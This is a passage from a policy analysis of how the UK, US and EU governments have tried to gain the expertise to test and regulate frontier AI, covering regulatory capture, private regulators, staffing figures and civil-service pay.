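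Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of those three thought that AI companies weren't yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't made a commercial success of their products, a reason that no longer holds. Another said that worries about barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. The former congressional staffer was more concerned, and suggested that a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

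These results count against treating every call for licensing as a plot, but they can't rule out that some were. Seventeen interviews with people chosen partly for convenience are a reasonable way to learn how policy insiders saw things in early 2024. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. Showing interviewees a table of mechanisms also makes them more likely to mention the ones listed.

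The study gives some reasons to doubt that expertise protects government. The former staffer said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, and that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone. Companies also pay for some of these experts. An expert paid by the industry may give honest advice but still have absorbed the industry's view of which questions matter. Wei and colleagues still recommend more technical expertise in government, but with independent funding.

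*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. If so, officials who accept that nobody in government understands AI may become easier to influence, whether or not the claim is true.

More recent work is more critical of the companies. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe corporate influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers analysed news articles around large international AI events, found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence that companies use these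 methods in public, but weaker evidence of how well the methods work, and it probably misses the private meetings that some of Wei's interviewees described.

### Build testing first and legislate later

Sunak shared Schmidt's reluctance to legislate, but he didn't trust the companies to assess themselves:

1. Nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet understand.
2. Government doesn't yet understand frontier AI.
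3. The companies can't be left to do the assessing, because they have a stake in the result.
4. So government should build its own testing teams.
5. Until those teams have learned enough, government should hold off legislating.

The case for testing teams is stronger than the case for postponing laws. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, had already proposed that governments invest in measuring the abilities and effects of AI systems, partly because ordinary lawmaking was struggling to keep pace. Measurement was meant to make policy better and quicker, and the proposal did not require governments to delay laws while they measured.

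Sunak's conclusion about delay follows only if every useful law depends on understanding the models first, and many don't. Legislators can draft a duty to report serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, or a power to demand test results without knowing how a neural network works, and these laws would help government gain the understanding that Sunak wanted to wait for. Anderljung and colleagues recommend such measures because regulators need to see what companies are doing before they can regulate it well.

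Several academics made related objections on the day of the speech, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak was too pessimistic about current understanding. He pointed to Europe's 1995 data protection directive and to laws against discrimination, which set out what society expects regardless of the technology involved. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds disagreed that government had to wait for full understanding. He argued that work on international rules should begin immediately because they would take so long to negotiate. Kieran Zucker, also at Leeds, objected that the plan would identify problems without any mechanism to limit the harm.

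Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham called regulating something we don't fully understand a core challenge. She suggested either mechanisms that move faster than government policymaking or a way of updating what compliance means as the technology changes. She also wanted external evaluation to be part of an approval process for releasing models. She pointed out that government, which Sunak had presented as the trustworthy assessor, has its own conflict of interest, since the same speech promised to keep Britain attractive to AI companies.

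Unlike some others who commented through the Science Media Centre, Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath found the promise not to rush regulation comforting. His research suggested that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities and that making them larger was unlikely to produce any, so he thought regulating against existential threats would be premature. His advice depended on that forecast, which has held up poorly. The models that UK AISI tested in 2026 could carry out long, multi-step cyber tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody needs to worry about hidden hazardous abilities.

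A policy of waiting also needs a condition for ending the wait, and Sunak never said what the testing teams would have to learn before ministers could legislate. New models keep arriving, so there will always be something important that officials don't understand. In the same passage, Sunak described not rushing to regulate as a "point of principle" and said that Britain would always have a presumption in favour of encouraging innovation. Those reasons for waiting would still apply after the testers had reported. By late 2026 UK AISI had been testing models for three years and still had no statutory right to see one.

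The best defence of Sunak is that mistakes in law are slow to correct. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that premature government action could "risk ossification", with outdated requirements left in force while the technology moves on. A testing team under voluntary agreements can change its methods in a week, but amending an Act of Parliament may take years. In *Government*, an article from the British think tank the Institute for Government, Gill and Shepley (2023) add that strict domestic limits on AI development may only gain time before someone develops the same thing abroad. They think this is worthwhile only if government uses the time to build international agreement or prepare the population.

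The same test applies to the time Sunak wanted before legislating. Britain used some of that time well by building a testing team. The case for waiting justifies caution about detailed technical requirements, but it is a much weaker argument against a short law that gives the testers access and lets Parliament update the details later.

### License private regulators

Hadfield and Clark doubt that government can solve the problem by hiring. They first released their proposal in December 2019, well before ChatGPT, and the latest version of the argument appeared in a law journal in 2026:

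1. Regulating AI will require sophisticated technical tools, not just written rules.
2. Government is bad at inventing such tools, even if it can recruit good engineers.
3. Companies can invent them, but then private managers decide questions of value that belong to voters.
4. So government should set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them.
5. Developers should have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and regulators should compete for their business.

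Their example is the risk that a model could help someone make biological weapons. Government would first announce a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would then license companies whose methods give high confidence that a model doesn't make such weapons easier for non-state groups to produce. The panel would keep re-examining these companies and could revoke their licences. Developers could switch testing companies for price or convenience, but in theory they couldn't switch to get an easier test, because every company would have to meet the same public standard.

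The argument here relies heavily on the claim that government can't innovate. Hadfield and Clark say that public engineers wouldn't have the incentives or support to develop regulatory technology, and that "this is just not what the public sector is good at". It is easy to find exceptions to this generalisation about public bodies, such as NIST's face recognition scorecards.

More troublingly, the panel needs the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone on it has to decide what "high confidence" means and whether a testing company's methods are any good. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this, saying that government must develop the technical expertise to evaluate private regulators and fund the work properly. They reply that government's job becomes smaller, because it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies using AI in some field.

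The proposal works for AI in hiring or banking, where there are thousands of companies to watch. It is weakest for frontier AI, where the 2023 claim about expertise was strongest, because there are only a handful of developers and government would be supervising five regulators instead of five companies. Hadfield and Clark also say that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and has to be able to lose some.

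Success is also hard to measure for some risks. Government could compare accident rates for self-driving cars among the clients of different regulators and drop the worst regulator. With biological weapons, ten years without an attack could mean that the regulators were excellent or that nobody tried. The panel would have to judge methods instead of results, as a government testing team would.

A regulator that depends on fees from the companies it regulates has a reason to please them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the 737 MAX as warnings. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their ratings, and no government body formally oversaw them. Hadfield and Clark conclude that their model needs a government willing to punish bad regulators, and acknowledge that it can't fix a lack of political will.

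The idea has nevertheless gained ground, and Schmidt was an early convert. In January 2024, eight months after his television interview, he argued in the Wall Street Journal for a market in AI testing companies, as Hadfield and Clark note. By then he must have thought that outsiders could learn to test developers' models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on the same proposal. It calls for competing private bodies to develop standards, evaluations and audits, and predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of this work. If they do, government testers would benefit too, so this isn't a reason to prefer private ones.

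State legislators have worked on parts of the scheme. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois put auditing into law with SB 315. A legal duty to undergo an audit stops a developer from cancelling it when the findings are unwelcome, but it doesn't make the auditor competent. The quality of a register also depends on the people who decide which auditors to list. An attorney general's office has plenty of lawyers, but it would probably have to hire or borrow people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

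Anthropic and OpenAI made less formal commitments in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the developer. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see things a visiting auditor would not, such as a worrying result that staff discuss but leave out of the final report. At Boeing, an outsider in the simulator room might have been more useful than lengthy certification documents.

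But the pledges leave out the parts of Hadfield and Clark's design that protect the public from a regulator that defers to the companies. Government doesn't license the evaluators, and the developers have no legal duty to keep them. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the companies can limit the evaluators' access and stop using their evaluations. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has to consider whether a harsh report will be the last one.

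### Self-policing returns

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reported in November that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

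This is Schmidt's conclusion with some outside auditing added, but his premise no longer supports it in the same way. When he said in 2023 that nobody in government could get it right, there was no American testing centre to cite as a counterexample. By 2026 there was a small one, and Associated Press reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. A government that wanted to check the companies' work could start there. The case for leaving the job to industry now needs another basis, such as a belief that oversight would slow American companies down.

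Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also being encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. One sensible answer is that government testers could repeat some of the private tests to check whose results are reliable. They would need access to the same models, and someone would have to act on a bad result. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA could at least ground the aircraft, but the accord gives nobody a comparable power over a model.

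## Hiring AI specialists into government

To check AI companies' tests, governments had to recruit specialists, mostly from the companies themselves or from a few universities and non-profits. Britain, the United States and the European Union began recruiting within about a year of each other, but under very different hiring rules. By the summer of 2026, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, while the EU's AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models under a binding law, had about 40 people in total.

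### From advertisement to first day

A badly written job advertisement loses good candidates. An engineer at an AI company may not recognise their own job in a notice about grades and general competencies. In October 2023 the Taskforce advertised on LinkedIn for a senior research engineer. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that it wanted someone with excellent knowledge of training, prompting or evaluating the latest models. American agencies also tried job fairs. At one fair that autumn, 32 agencies promoted about 100 roles to 4,500 possible applicants and made over a hundred hires as a result, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden.

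Candidates then have to show that they can do the work, and the government needs someone qualified to judge them. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists four interviews and a take-home exercise, which the candidate discusses with someone already doing the job. A department with one frontier researcher has almost nobody who can assess candidates this way, so the first good hires probably make later ones much easier. But candidates with other offers drop out during a thorough process.

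Under the ordinary US federal hiring procedure, personnel staff must rate and rank the applicants before a manager can hire one, and the best engineer may take another job before the ranking is done. After Biden's executive order of October 2023, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies "direct-hire authority" to skip the ranking for six kinds of AI job, including computer scientist and data scientist. OPM also allowed temporary "excepted" appointments of up to four years, for which agencies could modify the usual qualifications. By April 2024, about 30% of announcements for AI jobs used direct hire.

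Security clearance requirements rule out some people who would do the job well. The British programme manager needs SC, a clearance for regular access to secret material, and applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The advertisement encourages people of any nationality to apply. A Canadian who has worked in London since 2020 could therefore find it easier to get clearance than a British engineer returning after five years at a company in San Francisco.

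Conflict-of-interest checks are hardest on people from AI companies, because they often own shares in their employer or hope to return to it. The Frontier AI Taskforce applied its department's normal conflicts policy to every appointment, along with the standard rules on which jobs people may take after leaving government. Someone who expects to return to a lab in two years has to consider those rules before accepting a government job.

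Recruits may still wait to start work after they are hired. On 27 May 2026 the director of Tech Force, an American programme for hiring technologists, said it had hired about 200 people and estimated that ten of them had started. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) also quotes the housing department's chief information officer, who was just beginning background checks on the people he had chosen.

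Hiring across the US government took about 100 days on average in 2023, against OPM's target of 80. Tech Force's first hires started roughly five months after the program was announced. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, described a process lasting several months, during which some applicants took other jobs. The European Commission's call *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) closed on 8 September 2026 for posts spread over 2027, so successful applicants could wait from four months to more than a year to start.

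### Britain's growth from one researcher to more than a hundred

The lone researcher whom Hogarth found at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join two months earlier. The department had roughly 1,500 civil servants. The team then grew as follows:

| Date | Published figure |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | One researcher, with 3 years' experience |
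| September 2023, after 11 weeks | Over 50 years' collective experience |
| October 2023, after 18 weeks | 150 years' collective experience |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers |
| August 2025 | About 90 technical staff, out of about 250 |
| July 2026 | Over 100 technical staff |

The 2023 figures are from the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the May 2024 figure is from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Transformer reported the institute's own count for August 2025, and the latest figure is from DSIT's annual report (2026). Technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and August 2025. "Over 100" is a minimum, so it's unclear how much the team has grown since August 2025.

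Sunak's backing gave the Taskforce priority. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, which must have helped when a request was delayed in Whitehall. As an entrepreneur and investor, he also knew people a civil servant would have struggled to reach. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023, he met AI researchers who had been urging people they knew to join the Taskforce.

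The government appointed Ollie Ilott as the Taskforce's director because an outsider with good contacts may still not know how to get a contract signed. Hogarth admitted that he was still learning how to "speak 'civil service'". Ilott had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

The usual rules applied to the Taskforce. The Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's, and the department's top civil servant answered for the money. Hogarth later told Transformer that the institute could act like "great startups within government", and the article credits a design that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The rules and this freedom can be reconciled if ministers and senior officials made exceptions where they could and dealt with everything else quickly.

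The Taskforce also let people work for it without giving up their existing careers. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the Bletchley summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who had founded the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment, a temporary posting in which the original employer keeps the person on staff. These arrangements might attract researchers who would agree to a few months' work before a summit but would never apply for a permanent civil service job.

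For other skills, the Taskforce worked with outside organisations, and it had 11 partners by the end of October 2023. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, supplied a team led by Heidy Khlaaf, who had run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model. Another partner, ARC Evals, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. These partners gave the government skills within weeks that would have taken many months to recruit. But when the contracts end, the government loses most of that knowledge unless civil servants have worked closely enough with the partners to learn it.

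By May 2024 the institute had more senior researchers of its own, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was now chief technology officer. It had also announced a San Francisco office, for people willing to work for the British government but not to move to London, and a partnership with Canada's institute that would allow secondments between the two. DSIT has since set up an "AI sourcing function" to bring leading specialists into government.

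It's hard to say which of these measures helped most, because Britain introduced many of them at once. Money also helped, and London already had one of the world's largest groups of AI researchers, many of them at DeepMind. The Taskforce wrote in October 2023 that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. It couldn't match what companies paid, so it offered researchers the chance to build the first team of its kind in a G7 government.

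### Years of experience as a measure of capacity

Hogarth wanted people to judge the Frontier AI Taskforce by its researchers' total years of experience. That total rose from 3 to 50 to 150 in eighteen weeks, and the Taskforce presented the last increase as a tripling of the research team's capacity.

A team's total years of experience can mislead. Suppose one team has 25 full-time engineers with two years' experience each, and another has five professors with ten years each who work one day a week. Both can report 50 years of experience. But an evaluation that requires 50 person-days of work would take the engineers two days, if they could divide it perfectly, and the professors ten weeks.

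The total can also rise without the team growing. If all 25 engineers stay for a year, their combined experience rises from 50 years to 75. If five of them then leave, taking 15 years of experience with them, and a professor with 20 years joins, the total rises to 80 even though the team is four people smaller. These totals also don't measure whether anyone on the team can get a model to carry out a cyberattack in a test environment.

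The meaning of the 150-year figure also depends heavily on what the Taskforce meant by the "frontier" of AI. OpenAI published GPT-3, the first language model on anything like today's scale, in May 2020. Nobody could have had more than about three years and five months of experience with models that large by the end of October 2023. Reaching 150 years would have taken at least 44 people, but the institute counted only "over 30" technical researchers seven months later. So the 150 years must include a good deal of earlier machine-learning research, or people whom the later count left out. Earlier research can be very useful to a testing team, but it is not the scarce experience Schmidt was talking about.

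The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* later described this experience as over 50 years of "frontier-lab technical expertise". Hogarth hadn't claimed that all of it came from frontier labs. His researchers had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, but also at non-profits such as Redwood Research and at the Center for Human Compatible AI, a university research centre.

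The measure was defensible because the Taskforce was 11 weeks old and had no test results to show. The jump from 3 years of combined experience to 50 does prove that it had recruited several people who knew the field. The number of researchers, adjusted for part-time work, would have been just as quick to publish and harder to misread. Evidence of what the team could do would have been better still. The AI Security Institute gave some in May 2024, when it reported that its own AI agents ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Ranking that high takes much the same skill at drawing out a model's abilities as testing a dangerous model does.

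### The American talent surge and Tech Force

The United States set out to hire far more people than Britain, but for much broader purposes. Biden's executive order of October 2023 launched a National AI Talent Surge across the federal government. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, agencies hired more than 150 people directly in the first five months, and programmes that place technologists in government hired another 22. These figures exclude the Defense Department, which planned to hire thousands. Agencies outside defence planned over 500 more hires by September 2025 and reported that they currently needed over 350 more people.

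LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts the surge's hires at around 250 between October 2023 and October 2024. That is close to 244, the sum of the 172 hires in the first five months and the 72 that the placement programmes planned for that summer. Agencies' own hiring had made up by far the largest part of the earlier total, so either it almost stopped after March or the two sources counted different things. Agencies reported their own numbers, so some inconsistency wouldn't be surprising.

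Most of these people would not be testing frontier models. The totals cover "AI and AI-enabling roles", which include lawyers, programme managers and technical recruiters as well as engineers. The Department of Homeland Security was using direct-hire authority to recruit fifty technologists for work such as securing the border, making air travel easier and combating child abuse. Such hires may be justified, but they don't help a government judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

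The hires most relevant to Schmidt's claim were at NIST's testing centre. In its first months, the centre appointed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI and an adviser to the British Taskforce, as head of AI safety. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the American and British institutes both treated their staff's experience at frontier companies as a key measure of performance. Christiano could do more for the government's ability to test frontier models than many of the surge's other recruits combined.

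Many of the usual obstacles remained after the surge. OPM (2024) issued guidance on how to classify AI jobs and assess candidates, and set up a working group where recruiters and technical managers could share what worked. CSET's *Government as an Employer of AI Talent*, written in 2024 after roundtables at Georgetown University, nevertheless called the problem of hiring people to build government AI systems "far from solved".

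American agencies could already borrow specialists under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows staff exchanges with universities and some non-profits but not with companies. The Trump administration's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aims to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year jobs. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reports that more than 20 technology companies would help recruit and manage them, and that some managers would come from those companies temporarily.

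OPM screens the applicants and shares lists of eligible people with agencies, so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. In March, Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reported the first two lists, for software engineers and data engineers. By mid-April, three lists had more than 700 names. In late May, the director hoped to have 300 to 500 people at work by the end of the summer, well short of 1,000.

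OPM described Tech Force as a way to bring engineers and data scientists to the government's most complex, large-scale challenges, which in practice include modernising the housing department's computer systems. It isn't designed mainly to supply people to test frontier AI either. The programme is replacing people as well as adding them. FedScoop reported that the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT jobs since President Trump took office, so a full cohort of 1,000 would replace about 6% of them.

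### The EU AI Office's targets and vacancies

The European Commission's hiring rules reduce its pool of candidates for AI jobs. It wants about 40 contract staff to help enforce the AI Act during 2027, if the budget allows. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test. An engineer with a permanent job at an AI company would have to leave it for a one-year contract, and the test shows little about whether they can evaluate a model.

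The call describes the needed skills well. It covers people who can evaluate models and break their safeguards, and specialists in risks such as loss of control and biological weapons. But the 40 jobs also include lawyers, paralegals and enforcement coordinators, so perhaps only half will go to technologists. The hiring body needs the other staff because it has to prepare legal cases against large companies.

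The citizenship rule has exceptions. Euronews (2025) reported the Commission's position that EU institutions may employ people from outside the Union under certain conditions. Political opposition can still prevent such appointments. The Commission had earlier chosen Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist, for a senior competition post, but she withdrew after critics including President Emmanuel Macron of France objected to appointing someone from outside the EU.

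The AI Office was slow to reach its planned size. In May 2024, the Commission expected the Office to have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). An opinion article in the European Business Review later counted about 85, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. The Office had 100 staff in May 2025 and more than 125 that autumn, when it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In June 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had more than 140, two years later than planned. That August, an official put the figure at about 145 in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS.

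Only some of these people supervise frontier models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the same unit, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gave 37. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. The differences may come from vacancies, recent arrivals or whom each source counted.

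According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Office was adding 38 people at the end of July to monitor AI companies, which seems to contradict the other reports. If all 38 had been new hires, the Office's headcount should have risen sharply, but it was about 145 a few days later. The 38 were more likely the existing safety unit, which was starting to use its new powers.

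The AI safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025, while it prepared the code of practice for developers. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, filled in. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who would guide the evaluation of models, closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. A government can hire junior staff while senior posts are vacant, but good researchers like to know whom they'll be working for.

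The AI Office attracted some strong specialists. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety staff included Jan Brauner, who had worked at Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. At least two people left the Office for UK AISI in 2025.

Britain hired faster than the EU's AI Office, even though it had no AI law to enforce. It could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, while the AI Office faced pressure to balance its staff across 27 member states. Transformer also cites Britain's more flexible pay and larger starting budget, and quotes the researcher Siddhi Pal, who says European specialists often prefer London or Paris to Brussels. Some people considered working for both governments, so a larger pool of willing candidates can't fully explain Britain's lead.

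The number of staff the EU needs depends on how much checking it intends to do. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. They had 71 in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If nobody left, the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 would bring them to about 111. Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher quoted by Dagens PS, estimated that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people, when about 35 were doing that work. Both numbers are judgements and don't come from a workload study, but even half of Touzet's estimate would mean doubling the team.

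### Recruits with ties to companies or funders

Hiring from AI companies adds to the risk of regulatory capture. A former lab researcher might accept a company's explanation too readily because it comes from a friend, or avoid a harsh finding that would make it awkward to go back. But they may also know which internal tests companies tend to rush and what to ask for when a report shows suspiciously few problems. I think government testing teams need some people like this, but they shouldn't decide alone which risks to test or whether a result is good enough.

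Governments can deal with financial conflicts of interest fairly directly. When Britain appointed Hogarth, it announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. The Taskforce's rules on later employment can discourage officials from doing favours for a future employer. Rules cannot remove assumptions that specialists have shared for ten years, so a team also needs colleagues from other backgrounds and outside experts who can repeat its work.

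Secondees have a closer tie to their employers, since they still have a job to return to. This mattered little for Siddarth and Huang, whose non-profit had no frontier model to protect, but it matters more for the managers Tech Force borrows from technology companies. They take unpaid leave but may keep shares they have earned and not yet received. FedScoop says the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved this arrangement. Managers whose shares gain value when the company does well have a reason to protect it, even if nobody there contacts them.

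American criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. In late May, Tech Force expected its first manager from industry to start at OPM within a week, and about 15 more were waiting for agency placements. Where these managers work matters a lot, because a cloud company's manager who helps repair a benefits website raises fewer concerns than one who helps decide whether that company's AI model is safe. The safest rule for a testing centre would be to keep company secondees away from models made by their employer or its direct competitors, but there are so few frontier developers that this might leave them with little to do.

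Donors can also influence government by paying for experts. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that this network was directing lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harm AI was already doing. They also worried that the licensing rules it favoured would benefit leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder.

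Horizon replies that it doesn't pick fellows for their policy views or tell them what to advise. The offices choose their fellows and direct their work, and donors don't help select or place them. Supporters of such programmes can add that Congress pays for few technical staff of its own, so an office without a fellow may rely on a company's lobbyist.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy was giving fellows instructions, but it doesn't fully deal with selection. A donor who never speaks to a fellow still influences which subjects Congress knows about by paying for AI specialists and not for experts on wages or housing. People who already fear an AI catastrophe are also more likely to apply. Congress could fix much of this by hiring its own specialists with public money, in line with Wei and colleagues' advice that government expertise should have independent funding.

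Similar funding links existed in Britain. Open Philanthropy had given grants to two of the Taskforce's partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which both concentrate on catastrophic risks. But a testing team's biases are easier to catch than a congressional adviser's. If UK AISI reports that a model can break into a network, another team with the same access can repeat the test, whereas outsiders usually can't check advice given to a senator in private. Repeating the tests can't correct a poor choice of which risks to test, though, so UK AISI should publish which risks it decided not to examine and why.

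The Commission took a different approach when it finally filled the top job in its AI safety unit in January 2026. It chose Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecommunications policy and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but, according to tportal, no direct experience of AI safety. He is unlikely to be accused of bringing an AI company's outlook to the job, but he will have to rely on colleagues, including recruits from companies like Google, to judge whether a developer's safety tests are good enough.

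## What governments pay and what they compete against

Civil services usually grade each post by its responsibilities, and each grade has a minimum and maximum salary. This limits favouritism and keeps the wage bill predictable, but it sets officials' pay relative to that of other officials, while an engineer who can test a frontier model will compare the offer with one from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Governments have found several ways to pay more than their scales allow, but none comes close to what a senior researcher earns at a frontier lab.

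### Britain's technical allowance

UK AISI adds a large allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. Most of its technical offers come to between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The allowance is part of normal monthly pay, and staff can spend it as they like, according to AISI's *Careers* page. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance, towards a pension.

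| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 | £76,545–£86,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 | £98,719–£108,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 | £122,851–£132,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 | £146,613–£156,613 |
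| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 | £166,613 |

Level 3 is for people early in their careers. AISI advertised a six-month post at that level to study how AI influences people. It described the post as suitable for recent master's graduates or early-stage PhD students.

A level 7 researcher earns £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance. The employer pays a 28.97% pension contribution on the base alone. This adds £21,613, about 15% of the full salary, and brings the total to £166,613. At the same rate, a contribution on the full salary would be about £42,000, nearly twice as much.

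The pension contribution is also worth less to some recruits than its cash value. Each year of work under the main civil service scheme adds 2.32% of pensionable pay to an employee's annual pension, so a year at level 7 adds roughly £1,730 a year in retirement, protected against inflation. That is generous by private-sector standards, but a 28-year-old who plans to spend two years in government may care more about saving for a deposit on a flat.

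The top salary didn't rise between 2025 and August 2026, although prices did. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, IT Jobs Watch's copy of a 2025 AISI advertisement, lists £145,000 for level 7, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. By August 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so the researcher gained only about £1,690 in pension contributions.

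When AISI advertised for a Research Director in 2025, it said that senior technical staff generally earned £105,000 to £145,000 but that it would consider paying more for this post. The standard scale may stop just below £150,000 because, when Britain set up the institute, civil service salaries at or above that level generally needed a Treasury minister's approval.

These salaries are high compared with the rest of the civil service. In mid-2026 the institute advertised for someone to lead work on its pay and retention, at £44,620. That is more than a level 3 researcher's base salary, but the researcher earns at least £20,000 more once the allowance is included. New entrants to the pay job were expected to start at the bottom of the band. Such gaps are hard to defend to colleagues who work equally long hours, and they give a finance ministry a reason to keep allowances down.

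Governments can still pay more for ordinary seniority than for scarce skills. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a post responsible for "championing, coordinating and tracking" the use of AI across departments. Its maximum salary is £18,000 above the level 7 salary. The director's job may be harder to do well, but many more employers compete to hire someone who can run an agent evaluation.

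### The American ceiling and the ways over it

Most white-collar US federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. The government adds a percentage for the local labour market, based on average pay across many occupations, so a machine-learning engineer gets the same percentage as an accountant in the same area. For 2026 the President ordered a 1% general rise and left the local percentages at their 2025 levels, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*.

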